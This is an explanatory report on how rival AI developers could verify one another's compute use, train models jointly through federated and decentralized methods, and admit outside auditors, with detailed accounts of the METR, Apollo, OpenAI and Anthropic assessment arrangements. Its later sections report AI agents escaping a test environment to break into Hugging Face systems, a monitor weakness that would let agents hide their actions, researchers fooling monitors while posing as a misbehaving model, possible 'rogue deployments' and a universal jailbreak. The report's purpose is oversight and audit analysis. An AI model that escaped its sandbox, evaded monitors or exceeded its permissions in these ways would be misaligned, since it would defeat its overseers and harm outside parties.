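*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using records from the chips, called receipts. Software on the device would turn the detailed receipts into a general claim and release only that. This is harder when the claim is vague, such as that a model is "safe". If software couldn't convert the receipts, an inspector could study them in a controlled room and leave with only what they remembered. The proposal leaves open how to stop a developer from hiding extra computing, for example inside what it claims is training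 data.

Another approach repeats part of a training run to check the developer's account of it. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the record of a run includes fingerprints of the model's state during training. A checker chooses a block, which is a few layers of the model over a few training steps, and loads the recorded state into a protected environment. It confirms that the state matches the fingerprints, repeats the block's calculation and compares the results.

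The checker accepts any result within a set tolerance, because small numerical differences can arise even in honest training. *OVIG* (2026) also allows for such differences, and compares gradients, the values used to adjust the model's weights. It points out that training is difficult to repeat exactly on systems optimised for speed.

Checking a random sample of blocks would take less computation than repeating the whole run. If a fraction *p* of the blocks is false and the checker tests *n* blocks, the chance of missing every false one is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If B's run has 10,000 blocks and B has falsified 1 per cent of them, a checker who tests 300 repeats only 3 per cent of the run and has about a 5 per cent chance of missing the deception. If B has falsified only one block, the checker would miss it 97 per cent of the time.

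A correct replay shows that a declared job produces the declared result, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls faithfulness. But A may also want to know that C ran the job and ran nothing else. The paper uses the term uniqueness to mean that C couldn't in practice have produced a faithful declaration without running the job. It proposes accounting for a developer's total computing to limit how much the developer could use to forge a record. If C had 240,000 accelerator-hours and its verified jobs accounted for 235,000, the operator would know that 5,000 hours were missing, but not whether C had wasted them on failed jobs or used them for something forbidden.

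Cryptography might reduce the need to trust the hardware. A developer would provide a mathematical proof that a calculation had followed certain rules, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the data. *OVIG* says these proofs are still too costly and difficult to deploy for routine training of large models. No one has publicly demonstrated receipts, replay or cryptographic proofs for a frontier training run.

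Harack and colleagues propose combining special verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. The ordinary sites would keep records, and the jointly inspected site would check them without revealing their contents. They conclude that countries can't yet verify compliance with rules about what runs in a data centre, but could do so after about five years of serious effort.

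They are more optimistic about agreements to pool resources for a shared goal. They consider these agreements verifiable today because a joint institution can show its members how it used their contributions. This would work best for jobs that C was willing to let the institution's staff see.

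## Can rivals train a model together without showing each other their data?

Ten competing drug companies have trained a model together without showing each other their data. They used federated learning, in which each participant trains on machines it controls and shares only the resulting changes to the model. All ten got slightly better predictions. AI developers could use the same method, but it protects data much better than it protects a model's design, and each participant normally ends up with a copy of the model.

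### One round of federated learning

Every member starts a round with the same model. It trains its copy on its own data, subtracts the old weights from the new ones, and sends the difference, called an update, to a server. The server averages the updates and sends the result back, and the next round begins. Members with more data usually count for more:

new weight = old weight + Σ (nᵢ ÷ N) × updateᵢ

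Here nᵢ is the number of training examples member i has, N is the total across all members, and Σ means summing over the members. Suppose A, B and C have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples, and one of the model's weights starts at 2.00.

| Member | Share of examples | Weight after its own training | Update | Share × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2.10 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.80 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
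| C | 0.1 | 2.50 | +0.50 | +0.05 |

The last column adds up to +0.05, so the new weight is 2.05. If all three members counted equally, C's large update would raise it to 2.13. The server does the same sum for every weight in the model.

### What updates give away

The updates that companies send to a shared server can reveal information about their training data, even if the server never receives the data. In a membership inference attack, someone tests whether a model was trained on a record they already have. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) reports that such attacks are more than 90 per cent accurate on a single company's update. A drug company could use such an attack to find out that a competitor was working on a particular compound, and an AI developer might find out that a rival had trained on a certain publisher's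 archive.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server but still lets it calculate the total. Each pair of members agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B choose 7, A and C choose 4, and B and C choose 9. They apply these numbers to their figures from the last column of the table:

- A sends 0.06 + 7 + 4 = 11.06
- B sends −0.06 − 7 + 9 = 1.94
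- C sends 0.05 − 4 − 9 = −12.95

The random numbers cancel out, so the total is still 0.05, but the server can't work out what any one member contributed. The drug companies also added a number that only they knew, so their server couldn't read the total either.

The members do see the total. C can subtract its own update to learn what A and B contributed together, and if B and C share their updates, they can recover A's exactly. A larger group makes it harder to identify each member's contribution. Among the ten drug companies, an attacker could still learn that somebody had tested a compound, but not who, as long as all ten took part in every round. If one company left, the change in the total could help an attacker identify its data. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that let companies join or leave only in groups, which would hardly work in a pool of three.

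Differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record, would give a stronger guarantee, but the drug companies decided against it because it made their predictions too inaccurate.

### What the drug companies kept private

The companies' project, MELLODDY, predicted how molecules would behave in laboratory tests, for example whether they would be toxic. Most of the companies' test results were trade secrets that no patent yet protected. Even so, each company contributed "the better part" of its discovery data, according to the project's report on CORDIS, the European Union's research database. The data covered more than 2.6 billion results from over 40,000 kinds of test on some 21 million molecules, according to the main results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022).

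The model had two parts. All ten companies trained the first part, called the trunk, which turned a molecule's coded structure into a general description. Each company then trained its own second part, called the head, which turned that description into predictions for its own tests. The companies exchanged updates only for the trunk, so nobody else learned what a company was testing for.

Before loading its data, each company removed the names of its tests and replaced the chemical structures with numerical fingerprints. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even the fact that two companies had similar compounds was sensitive, so the project couldn't compare all the molecules across companies. All ten companies could see the algorithms and the anonymised test scores.

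Each company kept its data in its own account on Amazon's cloud. Owkin, an AI company, ran the central server that combined the updates, and the software company Kubermatic ran the shared tools. An outside security firm, Cirosec, audited the platform. Each company's own experts then reviewed the findings before all the partners approved the platform. After that, at least three drug companies had to check every code change for security problems before it went live.

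These precautions made the platform awkward to operate. Only a company's own staff could log in to its account, so outside engineers had to help them fix bugs without seeing the system. One company's mistake could create extra work for all the others. VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform* reports an estimated project budget of €18.4 million, with €10 million from the drug companies and most of the rest from public grants. Computing in the third and busiest year cost only about $1.2 million.

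### How much the companies gained

Every company's federated model beat the one it had trained alone. Federated training typically closed 4 per cent of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one for deciding whether a molecule was active, and 2 per cent for estimating how active it was. The companies' own models had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1 on the first task, according to a later review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. For a model that scored 0.70, closing 4 per cent of the gap would raise the score to 0.712.

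The models could also make confident predictions about more molecules. Oldenhof and colleagues report a gain of 10 per cent, and the review reports 12 per cent. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a scientist who had worked under the project's leader, gives a median of 5.5 per cent. The post adds that most of the new confident predictions were that a molecule would be inactive. A company can use such predictions to rule compounds out, which is less exciting than finding a new drug.

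The gains were markedly larger for safety tests and for tests of how the body absorbs and processes a drug than for other tests. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by less each time.

MELLODDY compared each federated model with one that a company trained alone, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the companies lost by keeping their data apart. *Federated Discrete Denoising Diffusion Model for Molecular Generation with OpenFL* (Ta, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares federated training with training on all the data in one place. The team, from Intel and the drug company AbbVie, trained a model to invent new molecules. The federated version produced valid and unique molecules about as reliably as the version trained on the combined data.

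Newer projects apply the approach to proteins or use different commercial terms. Five drug companies are running a pilot called FAITE for protein-based medicines such as antibodies, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. Companies test these medicines under different conditions and record the results in different formats, which makes it harder for a model trained on one company's data to work at another. Eli Lilly's TuneLab is a less equal arrangement, in which Lilly lets other companies use some of its models and in return trains those models on their data.

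### Training one language model at distant sites

Language models are much larger than MELLODDY's models, so their updates are larger too. In ordinary training, the machines exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. Training a model with 671 billion weights this way over ordinary internet connections would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

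DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) makes the exchanges less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, often dozens, before sending an update. Training for 30 steps between exchanges takes about a thirtieth of the communication that exchanging after every step would. The server averages the updates, as in federated learning, but also adds part of the change from earlier rounds, which produces a better model than plain averaging.

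Google has developed a version that doesn't wait for every site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that waits for a short grace period and then merges the updates it has received. A site that has been offline catches up later. Models of up to 9 billion weights trained this way did about as well on standard tests as models trained in the ordinary way. A separate announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could have over the same connections.

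This version could make borrowed chips useful for training as well as evaluations. Google tested it on a small model by keeping four groups of chips running throughout and adding others when they became available. With four extra groups for half the computing, training took 25 per cent less time. Ordinary training got no faster with the same extra chips, because moving the model to them and coordinating them took too long. A pool's members could therefore lend chips to a training run overnight and take them back in the morning without stopping the run.

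Google owned all the sites in these tests. Other groups have trained models across the public internet, sometimes with strangers.

| Run | Weights | Training data | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Approved contributors |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Anyone with suitable machines |
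| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | One company, on rented machines |

Orion-100B is the largest model in the table, but Cruz describes it in *Orion-100B* as a test of whether the system worked. His company, Macrocosmos, stopped training after about two days because of the cost. By then the model had been trained on a thousandth as many tokens (words and parts of words) as Covenant-72B. Another company, 0G, claims 107 billion weights for its system in *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training*, but describes it as a training framework rather than a finished model.

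Covenant-72B is the largest completed run of the four. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants contributed over its course, with about 17 in a typical round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates. The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and it did better on several other tests.

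The run was also small by frontier standards. If each participant used the minimum of eight GPUs, about 135 GPUs were contributing at once, less than a thousandth of the number at Colossus 1. By the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. B's imaginary 60-day run on 3,000 accelerators would take 18 times as many.

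Researchers disagree about how much infrequent communication reduces model quality. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats poorer merging of the updates as the trade-off for communicating less, whereas Google found that the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew. Nobody has published a test at frontier scale. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a developer could spread a ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

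### AI developers have more to hide

MELLODDY's members mainly wanted to protect their data. They could agree on a published type of model and let everyone inspect the code, because none of them was in the business of selling that model. A frontier developer's product is its model, and it keeps the architecture and training method secret as well as the data.

Federated learning can't easily hide an architecture, because each member has to run the model to train it. If A contributed its best design, B and C would have the design on the first day and the finished weights at the end. Confidential computing might hide the model even from the member whose machines were training it, but it would bring the same overhead and weaknesses as on any rival's hardware.

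A member could hide more of its training method. In DiLoCo, a site sends only the difference between its old and new weights, so A could choose its training data, or adjust its weights between exchanges, in ways that B and C couldn't see directly. The published runs used much the same method at every site, so it is unclear how well training would work if members used different secret methods. Keeping methods secret would also remove one of MELLODDY's main safeguards. The drug companies could trust each other's updates partly because auditors had checked the code that produced them.

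Secure aggregation also works poorly when members can leave and rejoin a run. If B loses its connection after A and C have sent their masked figures, the server gets 11.06 − 12.95 = −1.89 instead of the correct 0.11, because the random numbers shared with B no longer cancel. Some versions let the other members reconstruct B's missing numbers. MELLODDY left that feature out because a total without one company could expose that company's data, so all ten companies had to stay connected. Google's system tolerates missing sites, but its server can read each site's weights.

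Rival AI developers may also have less to gain from each other's data than drug companies do. MELLODDY's members had spent decades producing test results that nobody else had. Frontier developers train partly on public text that they can all collect. They also have private data, such as users' conversations and problems written by paid experts, but this is among the information they would least like a competitor to learn about.

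The method would suit a model that none of the rivals sells. Suppose A, B and C each have records of users trying to create malware and want a program that recognises such requests. They could start from a published model, train a common trunk on all their records, and keep private heads for their own rules about what to block. Like the drug companies, they would hide their data and share an ordinary design. They would still have to prevent the updates from exposing individual users, and keep the finished program away from people who wanted to practise evading it.

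### Unequal contributions and free-riding

If all three developers trained one model on the whole pool, C would use ten times as many accelerators as it owns, while A would use only 1.7 times as many. Yet they would all receive the same weights, so A would probably want something more in return, such as payment or earlier access.

Giving A's updates more influence wouldn't compensate A, since B and C would still get whatever the model learned from A's data. MELLODDY counted every data point equally, so companies with more data had more influence. The project also tried giving the companies more equal influence, but the resulting model was worse.

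The choice of formula can greatly affect how much each site's update counts. Google's server weights an update by the number of tokens the site has processed multiplied by its average number of tokens per step. This works well for sites of similar size. But if A processed six times as many tokens as C in the same number of steps, A's update would count 36 times as much as C's. A could avoid this by dividing its machines into six sites of C's size, each with its own copy of the model.

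A member might also contribute nothing useful and still collect the finished model. This was a risk for Covenant-72B because anyone could join and contributors earned rewards. A checking program applied a participant's update to the model and measured whether the model's errors on a small sample of text went down. If the update helped more on other text than on the text assigned to that participant, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, and its score fell. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates each round, and the system used about 17.

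Rivals with secret data would find this check hard to copy. The program needs access to each separate update, which secure aggregation prevents, and to samples of the text each participant was meant to use. A neutral assessor could instead test updates on its own questions, but members would have to trust it with their updates.

Economists would divide the credit by the Shapley value, which is the average improvement a member brings across every order in which the members could have joined. An exact calculation would need a separate training run for every possible group of members, which means seven runs for three developers and 1,023 for ten companies. Oldenhof and colleagues consider this infeasible in many real cases and say that ways to score contributions privately are largely unexplored.

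A participant could also sabotage the shared model. MELLODDY's risk analysis assumed that no company would do this, because a saboteur would need good predictions too. A developer with a better model of its own would lose much less by spoiling the shared one. Covenant-72B limited the damage by scaling down unusually large updates so that no participant could dominate a training round, but a harmful update of normal size could still get through.

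### Who keeps the weights

Each MELLODDY company kept the common trunk and its own head, and all ten planned to use the models in their own research. Covenant-72B's developers published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. Neither arrangement would suit rivals who want to sell the trained model and keep it from everyone else.

The members could agree by contract to share the income or to use the model only for certain purposes. But in DiLoCo every site holds a full copy of the model throughout training. If C left halfway through, it could take the half-trained model and finish training it alone, and the others might struggle to prove that C's next product was built from the joint model.

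Orion-100B used a different design that could make the members more dependent on each other. It split the model into 16 consecutive parts and put each part on separate machines, which passed partly processed text from one part to the next. If A, B and C each held different parts, none of them could run the finished model alone. They would have to keep the partly processed text they exchanged from revealing their data, and any one of them could shut the model down for the other two by disconnecting.

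## Who may test and audit what runs in the pool?

Rivals that share machines will each want someone other than a competitor to check what the others are doing. An outside assessor could test a member's model, audit that member's safeguards, or audit the pool's operator. Several developers already let outsiders test their models and examine their safeguards, but searches up to early December 2026 found no published audit of an operator that runs machines for rival developers.

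### Testing a model, a company or an operator

In a model test, the assessor sets tasks and studies what the model does. In June, for example, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A test like this measures what the model can do, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would notice if the model misbehaved.

To find that out, an assessor has to examine the company. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected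 its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

An assessor can also check a company's written case that its models are safe. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating AI research, including whether Anthropic had provided enough evidence for its claims. METR published both the original review and an update, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

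An audit of the pool's operator would deal mainly with logs and buildings, and wouldn't require access to anybody's model weights. Suppose the operator interrupted 40 jobs last month and 28 of them were C's. The auditor would compare each interruption with the priority rules and check what ran next on the machines C lost. C may have submitted more jobs that the rules allow others to interrupt, or A's staff may have been favouring A. The auditor would also check who had opened the usage records and whether the operator had installed security updates. The auditor would need to visit the site, because an attacker with brief access to a server can defeat some confidential computing with a cheap circuit board.

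A good result on one audit doesn't imply a good result on the others. C's model could pass every safety test while A's staff were reading C's booking records, and a fair operator could be running a dangerous model.

### What each level of access can answer

Developers and assessors have no standard scale of access, but their agreements so far suggest five levels.

| What the assessor can use | Questions it can answer | What may stay hidden |
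|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | What can an ordinary user get it to do? | Abilities that the safeguards block |
| Queries with safeguards relaxed and the model's written reasoning visible | What can it do at its most capable, and does it write down plans to deceive? | Whether the written reasoning reflects its internal calculations |
| Weights, or tools for observing the model's calculations | Does it have abilities or tendencies that its answers don't reveal? | How it acquired them |
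| Training records and saved versions from during training | When did a behaviour appear, and did training reward it? | Whether staff noticed or acted |
| Code, monitoring systems, internal messages and staff | Do the safeguards work, and does the company follow its own policy? | Whatever the company still withholds |

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol at the second level. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, a "railfree" version with relaxed safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. Relaxing the safeguards matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and anyone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

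An assessor also needs enough time with the right version of the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards on GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before release, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the fix worked.

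A shared pool could help most with the first three levels. C could load its model into the approved testing program from the earlier example, and the assessor could query it without receiving the weights. The operator would also have to contain the tests, since OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models went beyond the intended boundaries of evaluations run by two outside testers.

The pool can't supply the rest of what an assessor needs, which is access to C's training records, messages and staff. Even an assessor with 500 free accelerators would need C's permission for that. But if C had trained its model in the pool, the operator would have its own record of when each job ran and how large it was. The assessor could use that record to check whether C had left a training run out of its account.

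### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round of assessments inside the company. thezvi quotes OpenAI's post and Apollo's announcement at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor and subject | What it may see | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: whether models could secretly work against their developers | Selected models and saved versions, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, after OpenAI requests redactions |
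| METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records | None reported | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
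| Goodfire: what happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | None reported | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assessment is the most fully described. It will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. To test the claim about training, Apollo can look at the tasks a model attempted, what it wrote while attempting them and how training rewarded it. Apollo couldn't learn that history by querying the finished model.

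Apollo can study only the models and periods that OpenAI agrees to. OpenAI can withhold material for security, to protect intellectual property, or because providing it isn't technically feasible. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed not to hide something merely because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says that OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

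A separate rule applies to conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning from the monitoring system, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, though readers may not learn what was left out.

METR has more freedom to set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

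Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the agreements fall well short of this. She said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

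Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and makes the final decision on much of what they examine. The magazine has an interest in the matter because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support much of the criticism.

thezvi points to a different gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce's follow-up would come closest, because it would look at how test results affect the decision to release a model. For now the agreements are better suited to finding faults in particular models and tests than to judging how OpenAI runs itself.

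### Anthropic's embedded assessors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded assessors in September 2026 and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic took its first large step towards this on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had roughly the same access as its own risk teams.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Assessors in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. In the top two tiers, Anthropic can require redactions, which the assessor can publicly dispute. METR is the only assessor in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic has encouraged its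 staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

The other partnerships are less advanced. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded assessor Anthropic named, but in October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

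METR has published reviews of two sections of the August report, on 20 October and 5 November. It had already reviewed part of the February report before the new arrangement began, so the reviews alone don't show how much employee-like access adds. Better evidence would be a published finding that METR could have made only from internal messages or interviews.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But unlike a bank, which can't choose or dismiss its examiners, Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to let another assessor, AISI, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. OpenAI's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart are also voluntary.

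### The White House Accord's deadlines

The companies that signed the White House accord met US officials on 3 December 2026 and accepted dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, according to a White House statement quoted by CNA.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls that stop models entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways |
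| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord does not clearly explain how an outside review should work, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract that gives its auditor very little access. OpenAI has already described its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports.

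The deadlines concern the safety of each company's own models. SpaceX's auditor could examine Grok in detail without asking how SpaceX treats Claude at Colossus. A compute pool would need an additional commitment covering how the operator treats other companies' models.

### One assessor, four rivals

In a single exercise in February and March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at four competing developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes a separate private report for each company. METR then published a general report on all four companies.

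METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says it could reach a conclusion with fewer caveats than in earlier projects because the study was broader and its access deeper. METR wrote the report for its supporters, so it isn't a neutral judge of its own success, but no single company could have given it the same view of the industry.

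As part of the exercise, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, which matters because current models do much of their difficult reasoning in writing. METR took part in a similar test at OpenAI a few months later.

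Apollo also works across companies. In February 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored near-perfectly on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research. That month it also declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. An assessor that can publicly decline is partly protected from companies that want its approval without giving it enough to base an assessment on.

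### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without a common assessor. OpenAI ran its internal tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company gave the other special API access, but not model weights, and relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests.

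In August, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of their tests of each other's models. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users sought help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models prioritised the right instructions well but did less well against jailbreaks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. The Claude models also refused up to 70 per cent of questions when unsure of the answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more but invented more facts, as iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests Amid Fierce AI* reported.

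A rival's tests can unintentionally favour its own models. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, and most of the tests used a text format that may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, according to a summary by Learn Anthropic. Any such bias would have worked against OpenAI's models, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is more convincing than its criticism of GPT-4o.

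iAfrica reports that shortly after the tests, Anthropic ended OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's programming tools before the release of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that its use was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for evaluation and safety work, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*.

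The distinction between testing a rival's model for safety and testing it for competitive purposes is easier to write into a contract than to enforce. If OpenAI asks Claude to find a flaw in a program, OpenAI could use the answer to assess the danger of hacking or to compare Claude with its own next product. The binding agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing in September 2026 would stop each company from keeping the other's data, but the testers would still remember where the rival's model did well.

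Cross-testing also leaves most of an auditor's questions unanswered. In 2025 each company could study how the other's public models behaved, but neither could inspect the other's training records, monitoring systems or release decisions. Rivals are unlikely to share these with each other, so a third party has to inspect them.

### Could a shared assessor leak secrets?

An assessor that works for several rivals learns secrets from each of them. METR's staff have learned ways around the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher who had seen a good defence at one company might recommend it to the other without meaning to betray anyone. The public might be safer if she did. But a company that had spent a year developing the defence could reasonably object, and it would object much more strongly if she passed on a training method.

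Developers have said in negotiations that they worry embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, two people told Reuters. The measures under discussion include having employees watch assessors as they work and stopping anyone from being embedded at two companies at once. The Indian Express carried the report under the title *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*.

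Separate teams are the most direct remedy. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and limits who knows what within its own organisation. In the pool, one team could assess A and another B, without sharing files. But the team at B might then miss a fault that their colleagues had learned to recognise at A, which removes much of the benefit of sharing an assessor. Separate teams also need more people, with six per developer making 18 for A, B and C. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that few organisations can do this work.

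A ban on simultaneous postings would still let a researcher finish at A on Friday and start at B on Monday. A six-month gap would protect A's launch date, which would probably be public by then, but might not protect a design that A expected to use for years. The assessor could set the gap according to what each person had seen, so someone who had only scored test answers could move sooner than someone who had read training code.

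For the summer test at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers worked on site using OpenAI devices that never left the building, and someone accompanied them throughout their visits. These precautions would make it hard to copy code or weights, but the researchers could still remember ideas they came across. Escorts may also discourage employees from speaking frankly. In a pool, the choice of site would matter too, since an assessor examining C's model in A's building would be watched by C's competitor.

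The assessor can protect secrets even from readers of its reports by limiting what it sends out. After the summer test, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public received a broad summary. METR similarly sent private reports to each company in the four-company study. In a pool with only three members, though, removing names doesn't hide much. If the assessor announces that one of the pool's models failed a test, B knows whether the model was its own. If it wasn't, B can identify A once C says the model wasn't C's either.

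Short summaries also make the assessor's work harder to check. Readers who learn only that a model "passed" can't judge whether the test was difficult. The pool could publish the test method, the hours of machine time and the level of access with every result, and keep the transcripts and the details of any weakness private. Readers could then tell a serious test from a quick one while learning little about the model's design.

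A pool also needs to settle who decides what to remove from an assessor's published findings. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. After the summer test, METR and Redwood couldn't disclose where OpenAI had made redactions. Anthropic's October terms are better for readers because Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, can redact only narrowly defined categories, and must accept public criticism of its redactions. A pool could adopt those terms and let an outside arbitrator see any disputed passage, so that neither the assessor nor the developer makes the final decision.

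None of these measures would stop a determined spy, but a developer can keep its most valuable secrets from assessors who don't need them, as Anthropic does with its model architecture. For routine tests in the pool, the approved testing program could return a few agreed scores without anyone looking inside the model. The people with wider access could then concentrate on assessing safeguards and staff, which requires human judgement.

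### The Hugging Face inquiry and the dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones. There was too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or missing important details.

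The terms of the inquiry also drew criticism. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, told OpenAI that the company had dictated the audit's terms and allowed data on only one week of the operation. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed private information, although the researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same. An assessor with data on only one week may be able to support everything it publishes and still miss what happened in the other weeks.

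Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on it.

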